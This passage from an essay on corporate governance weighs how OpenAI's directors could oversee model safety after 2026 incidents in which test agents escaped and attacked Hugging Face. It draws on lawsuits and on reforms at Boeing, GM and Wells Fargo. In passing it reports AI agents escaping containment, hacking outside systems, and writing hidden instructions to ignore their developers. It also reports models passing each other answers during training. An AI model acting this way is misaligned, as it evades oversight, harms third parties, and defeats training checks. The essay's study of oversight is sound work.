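The Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors answer mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Not For Private Gain says that, in principle, these offices could step in if the Foundation kept Group directors who undermined the mission. They could also step in if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons.

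Unlike a stockholder, the attorneys general can also enforce the specific commitments OpenAI made to them when it restructured. If OpenAI failed to give the Foundation access to its staff, for example, an attorney general could object without proving what any director was thinking. The agreements are therefore a more practical way to enforce oversight than a claim of bad faith, but only if the two offices learn of a breach and choose to act.

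Private individuals have much less power here. Elon Musk sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its original mission, but a jury decided in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to CNA's *Instant View*. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

Both attorneys general are now investigating the company. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the Delaware Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. A subpoena does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, so it does not test whether the directors met their duties. It could still matter to the directors because Delaware's attorney general represents the Foundation's beneficiaries and could use what she learns in a later case.

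California served its own subpoena around the start of October, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. It is the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

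Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. He wants the court to make OpenAI test safely, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties.

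The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. But for a company of OpenAI's size, an order changing how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

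The state's central allegation about oversight is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter much to the state's case, but the difference would be crucial in a suit against directors, because a director who ignored a known sign may have acted in bad faith, while one who missed it was at most careless.

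OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company took the problem seriously, had published detailed reports and would continue to work with Bonta's office. METR has lent some support to the claim that the problem is widespread, telling Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a weakness that competitors share can still be dangerous, and OpenAI's directors are responsible only for their own company.

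No court has ruled on California's allegations, and the suit does not directly test the directors' duties. It names the two organisations and 100 unidentified defendants, but no director. Bonta later wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Oversight cases use similar language about directors, but Bonta was describing the company. A court could find that OpenAI misled the public or created a nuisance without deciding what any director knew.

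Four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI and four other AI companies under the same competition law on 12 November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows that they too are suing companies, not directors on a company's behalf.

California's case could still produce the evidence a stockholder would need. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages are unlikely to show what managers told the directors. If the lawsuit continues, the state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, including members of the safety committee.

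## Which reforms worked elsewhere and which would suit OpenAI

Lawsuits can reveal what directors knew, but they don't ensure that directors will hear about the next problem. Boeing, General Motors and Wells Fargo introduced reforms meant to fix this after their scandals, and enough years have passed to judge the results. Boeing's directors now hear about safety at every meeting, but a panel still blew off one of its aircraft. Wells Fargo needed more than seven years to satisfy a regulator that had stopped it from growing. OpenAI already has versions of several of these reforms. Its most serious gap is that no published rule requires anyone to tell the safety committee immediately about a dangerous event.

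### Boeing's new safety system

After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing's board created a temporary committee, which made its recommendations in September 2019. On its advice, Boeing set up a safety organisation that answered to both senior managers and the board's new Aerospace Safety Committee. The new organisation's duties included investigating concerns that employees raised anonymously. Boeing's engineers also began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of the businesses whose schedules they might delay. In January 2021 the company appointed Mike Delaney as its first chief aerospace safety officer.

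The settlement of the stockholders' suit required Boeing to run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years for employees who do certification work on behalf of the FAA. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the regulator. An ombudsperson lets them report pressure from a manager without going through that manager. Within a year, Boeing also had to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and it had to keep at least three such directors.

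These changes gave the board the reporting channel it had lacked before the crashes. They were also meant to help more facts reach the board by giving engineers and certification staff more independence from managers with delivery targets.

### The door-plug accident and Boeing's record since

Boeing's reforms had been in place for years, and its safety committee was meeting regularly, when a door plug, the panel over an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024.

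Congress had ordered the FAA to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, and the panel had nearly finished its review when the accident happened. In February 2024 it published 27 findings, based on more than 4,000 pages of company documents and over 250 interviews. It described a "disconnect" on safety between senior managers and the rest of the company. Employees, including some very senior managers, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people who used them. The panel found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with staff who worked on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

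In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow the company's procedure for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated breaches of that procedure. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

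Boeing's directors had learned of some of the underlying problems, including a rate of wrongly certified manufacturing steps that was not improving. The new committee had therefore given the board a source of information it had lacked, but the board still did not get the factory under control. Directors might have achieved more by requiring managers to slow production until the figures improved than by asking for another report. But one accident does not prove that the committee was useless, because nobody knows how many others it has prevented.

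The ombudsperson programme has a mixed record too. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The programme was supposed to prevent this kind of pressure, although the colleague had correctly judged that the aircraft did not comply.

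Boeing reported that submissions to its internal complaint channel, Speak Up, rose more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 from a year earlier. Employees may have trusted the channel more, or the accident may have given them more to complain about. The FAA also limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month after the accident, and did not let Boeing raise it to 42 until October 2025. So Boeing, like Wells Fargo, improved while a regulator was restricting its growth.

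### General Motors' staff reporting programme

In April 2014, two months after the first ignition-switch recalls, GM started Speak Up for Safety, a programme that let employees report possible defects without first persuading their managers. It also appointed a head of vehicle safety, who was to give regular updates to the chief executive and the board. GM recalled about 30 million vehicles that year. A high number of recalls can be a good sign, since it may mean a company has stopped explaining defects away.

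It is hard to know how much of this was due to the reporting programme. GM also dismissed 15 employees over the ignition switch, hired more safety investigators and accepted close federal supervision of its recall decisions. Engineers who reported defects in 2014 also knew that the company was under national scrutiny.

In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a GM subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but Cruise's representatives did not properly explain it at those meetings. Cruise failed to inform regulators rather than directors, but the case shows that a parent company's reporting programme may change little at a fast-moving subsidiary.

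### The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve treated Wells Fargo more severely than any regulator had treated GM. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. To have the limit removed, Wells Fargo had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and pass an independent review. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

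The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025, much later than the bank had expected. In 2020 the Democratic staff of a House committee reported that the directors had let managers send regulators one inadequate plan after another. Two directors, including the board's chair, resigned soon after. In 2022 a consumer regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled car loans, mortgages and bank accounts, some of it for conduct that had continued after 2018.

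The limit therefore did not produce quick results. But the penalty grew every year that Wells Fargo delayed, whereas a fine ends once a bank has paid it. Directors who might have tolerated a slow repair had to explain to stockholders why competitors were expanding and the bank was not. A limit on growth is thus a good remedy when a board ignores warnings. It is less suitable when problems never reach the board, because an employee who discovers a new one may be reluctant to report it if doing so could keep the limit in place for another year.

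The limit also hurt some innocent customers. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

### A safety committee with its own staff

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the counterpart of Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee, which mainly addresses the lack of a reporting channel. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose amending corporate law to require such a committee at every AI startup. That would help at companies without one, but OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general already require it to keep its committee.

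The committee's main weakness is that it relies on managers for information. When it became independent of management in 2024, senior managers were to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, according to The Decoder's *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before its release. Reviewing models at the earlier stages is an important improvement, because a research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not require managers to bring any particular decision to the directors, though an unpublished rule might.

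A whole safety organisation reports to Boeing's committee. OpenAI's committee could begin with two or three OpenAI Foundation employees who can read incident logs and sit in on safety reviews. They would let part-time directors check what managers tell them, which is the best protection against false reports. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake in the business at close to $200 billion, so the cost of employing them would be trivial.

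### Expert directors

Experts on a board help most when warnings are given but go unheeded, because they can recognise a serious technical problem described in dull language. OpenAI's safety committee already has strong expertise. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI announces new independent board oversight committee focused on safety*, its members in 2024 were a former head of the National Security Agency, a technology chief executive, a former general counsel of Sony and Zico Kolter, who studies how AI safeguards fail. Paul Christiano has since joined, bringing knowledge of AI alignment.

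Boeing's settlement required three directors with relevant experience, but the door plug still came off. OpenAI would probably benefit more from giving Kolter and Christiano more time and reliable information than from adding a fifth or sixth expert.

### Direct access to employees

When facts don't reach the board, the obvious remedy is for directors to talk to employees directly. OpenAI's committee can do this using the Foundation's right of access to staff, and California law requires a quarterly report to officers and directors on certain anonymous complaints. But both only work if employees are willing to speak. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging them from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company denies punishing anyone for raising concerns, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

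Boeing's experience suggests that a phone line or email address for complaints is not enough if managers can still use pay to punish the people who complain. At OpenAI, one director could personally receive complaints, and the committee could ask to see the company's reasons before it dismissed a safety researcher who had used the channel. The company could still dismiss such a researcher for leaking secrets, but it would first have to show a director its evidence.

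Directors could also make routine visits. Kolter might spend an afternoon each month with the people who respond to alerts. In June 2026, they knew much more about the agents than their superiors did. Employees may find it easier to answer a question that a director asks everyone than to make a formal complaint.

### OpenAI's incident-reporting process

Under some pressure, OpenAI introduced a process in September 2026 for reporting "misalignment", its term for behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Its officials had known that agents took over a dormant German wiki that spring but chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion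 into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after outsiders made it public.

Under OpenAI's new process, any employee may flag a suspected case, and senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

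OpenAI published six reports on the first day. One described an unreleased model that had written instructions in its own summaries to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models had used an internal software repository to pass one another answers during training. The earliest case dated from October 2025, almost a year before the public learned of it.

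The process makes it harder for a worrying fact to stay within one team, and OpenAI deserves credit for allowing any employee to start it. But the findings go to managers. Fried and Sabin note that employees who think their superiors are wrong to keep an incident private can appeal to senior leadership, but the published accounts describe no appeal beyond that. An employee whose complaint is about senior leadership needs to be able to reach the committee.

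The timetable also concerns publication. An attack on another company would probably be a complex case, and complex cases have no deadline, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. Publishing slowly can be justified because details of an unrepaired flaw can help criminals and the victim may need time to respond. Neither reason justifies a delay in telling OpenAI's own safety committee.

### Outside assessors

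Outside assessors can protect directors against false reports and find things that managers don't know. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, sets out the terms of the agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
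| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of the tests OpenAI uses to check models' alignment after training | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

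Some of Apollo's terms are better than critics might expect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

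The most important objections concern access. In many cases OpenAI can approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article relies largely on the published terms. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed. All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn saw the agreements as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, according to the newsletter thezvi.

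OpenAI argues that it has to balance deep access for assessors against security and confidentiality. That is fair, because each extra person with access to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it. But security hardly justifies letting the company choose which of its engineers an assessor may interview. An assessor who meets only the people OpenAI selects might never meet the on-call engineer who saw the first alert.

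OpenAI's assessors will be in a much better position than Johns Hopkins was with Theranos because they can test the models themselves, but they will still need time. Mother Jones points out that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack initially had only two days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents that it considered less reliable than human researchers.

The published terms cover in detail what the assessors may tell the public, but not how they would report to the Safety and Security Committee. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave each company a private report, then published a version that included confidential details only where the company had approved them. OpenAI's committee could easily fix the gap in its own arrangements by asking for the full private version of every assessment at the same time as managers get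 it. Its members already have access to confidential information, so their copy would not need the redactions that a public report might. Better still, the committee could choose the assessors and set some of their questions.

### How soon would the committee meet?

A warning that has to wait for the committee's next meeting may reach it too late. Suppose the committee meets every 91 days, about once a quarter, and a warning is equally likely to be raised at any point between meetings. The chance that the committee meets within a given number of days of the warning is then that number divided by 91, up to 100%.

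OpenAI traced an alert to its hacking test on 27 June 2026, 14 days before agents attacked Hugging Face. If the committee meets every 91 days, the chance of a meeting in that time is 14 ÷ 91, or about 15%. Agents first reached the internet without permission on about 26 May, 46 days before the attack, and the chance of a meeting in that longer period is about 51%. The table also shows the chances if the committee met more often.

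| Warning | Days before the next disaster | Meetings every 91 days | Every 30 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's server break-in, 5 July 2026 | 6 | 7% | 20% | 43% |
| OpenAI's alert, 27 June 2026 | 14 | 15% | 47% | 100% |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, about 26 May 2026 | 46 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Boeing's first 737 MAX crash, 29 October 2018 | 132 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

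These figures are high estimates because they don't allow for managers sending out the papers before the meeting. If the papers go out a week ahead, the chance that they include the warning on a quarterly schedule falls from 15% to 8% for the June alert, and from 51% to 43% for the May incident.

Boeing's board met during the 132 days, as any board with quarterly meetings would have, so its meeting schedule was not the main problem. The schedule matters far more for OpenAI, where even a committee that met every two weeks would probably have missed the server break-in, and few part-time directors could attend 26 meetings a year.

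### An immediate-notice rule

A better solution is to require managers to tell the committee about certain events within 24 hours, regardless of when it next meets. Under this rule, the directors would have had about 45 days to act after the May incident and 13 after the June alert.

The rule should depend on facts that an engineer can confirm without deciding how much they matter. For example, it could apply whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, contacts agents it should be isolated from, or gains administrator-level control of a system. A rule that covered only "serious safety incidents" would probably have failed in June, because the responders did not think the test needed to stop.

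The notice should also name a witness a director can call. A manager who misunderstands an incident will write a misleading notice, however quickly it arrives. Kolter might have seen the danger in agents messaging one another even if the person reporting it had not.

California's SB 53 does not fill this gap. It generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, unless the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if the June alert had qualified, which is doubtful, the deadline would have fallen a day after the attack began.

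An immediate-notice rule would take a significant amount of directors' time. OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times over a period that is not public. If there were 80 notices in a year, one would arrive every four or five days. At half an hour each to read and discuss, they would take the chair about 40 hours a year. That is reasonable for the person responsible for the safety of OpenAI's models, but convening the whole committee for every notice would be too much.

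False alarms are a bigger worry. If only four of the 80 notices mattered, Kolter would read 19 harmless ones for every important one, and might start to skim. The committee's own staff could sort the notices and look for patterns. The committee could then hold an emergency call only when an agent had got outside OpenAI's systems or a similar incident had happened before. Under that rule, it would have held a call in May.

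Directors might also start doing managers' work. A director who gets an alarming message may start telling engineers how to repair a server, which she is unlikely to do well. Managers might also take a director's silence as permission to continue. To avoid both problems, the committee could decide whether a test may restart and leave the repairs to managers. The 2026 Boeing ruling should reassure any directors who fear that every notice they receive will become evidence against them in court, since the judge refused to treat every report of a problem as a red flag.

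These drawbacks seem worth accepting. Most are demands on directors' time, and the alternative is to let the people running a test decide whether the directors hear that it has gone wrong.

### Public reports

Public reports can help expose false accounts given to the board and facts that never reached it, though usually only after the event. An employee may recognise an incident that the company has described too mildly, and a director may learn of one that nobody mentioned at a meeting.

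Boeing began publishing annual safety reports in 2022. OpenAI Group has to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon. The campaign wanted the report to explain how the company had informed the committee of incidents and what the committee had done in response. Managers will presumably write the report, so the committee should add a section of its own. Without revealing how any model works, that section could state how many notices the committee received, how long each took to arrive, and how many tests or releases the committee delayed.

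Publishing a rule can also tempt a company to narrow it. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California and European law. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework, because it largely covers models OpenAI deploys externally, while the older one also covers internal deployments. A report limited to released models would reveal little about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

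### Outside limits on growth

No regulator has a power over OpenAI like the one the Federal Reserve used on Wells Fargo. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and the company says it has paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But because OpenAI sets these limits itself, it can also decide when to lift them.

California's lawsuit could lead to a stronger reform, because the state wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. Reuters reports that members of Congress are also discussing a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A law could forbid a company from training a larger model until it passed an audit, since an audit alone would not limit growth.

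Choosing what to limit would be harder at OpenAI than at a bank. A cap on revenue would hurt ChatGPT's ordinary business without making tests safer. A cap on the computing power used for training would address the danger more directly, but researchers can make models more capable without more computing power. It would be most sensible to limit the risky activity itself, such as hacking tests that use the most capable models. An outside assessor could confirm that the company had fixed its safeguards before those tests resumed. The limit would then last weeks instead of seven years and would hardly affect customers.

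The committee could try this without waiting for a court or Congress. It could require that a test stay stopped after an agent escapes until the directors have a written explanation of how the agent got out and an engineer outside the testing team has checked the repair.
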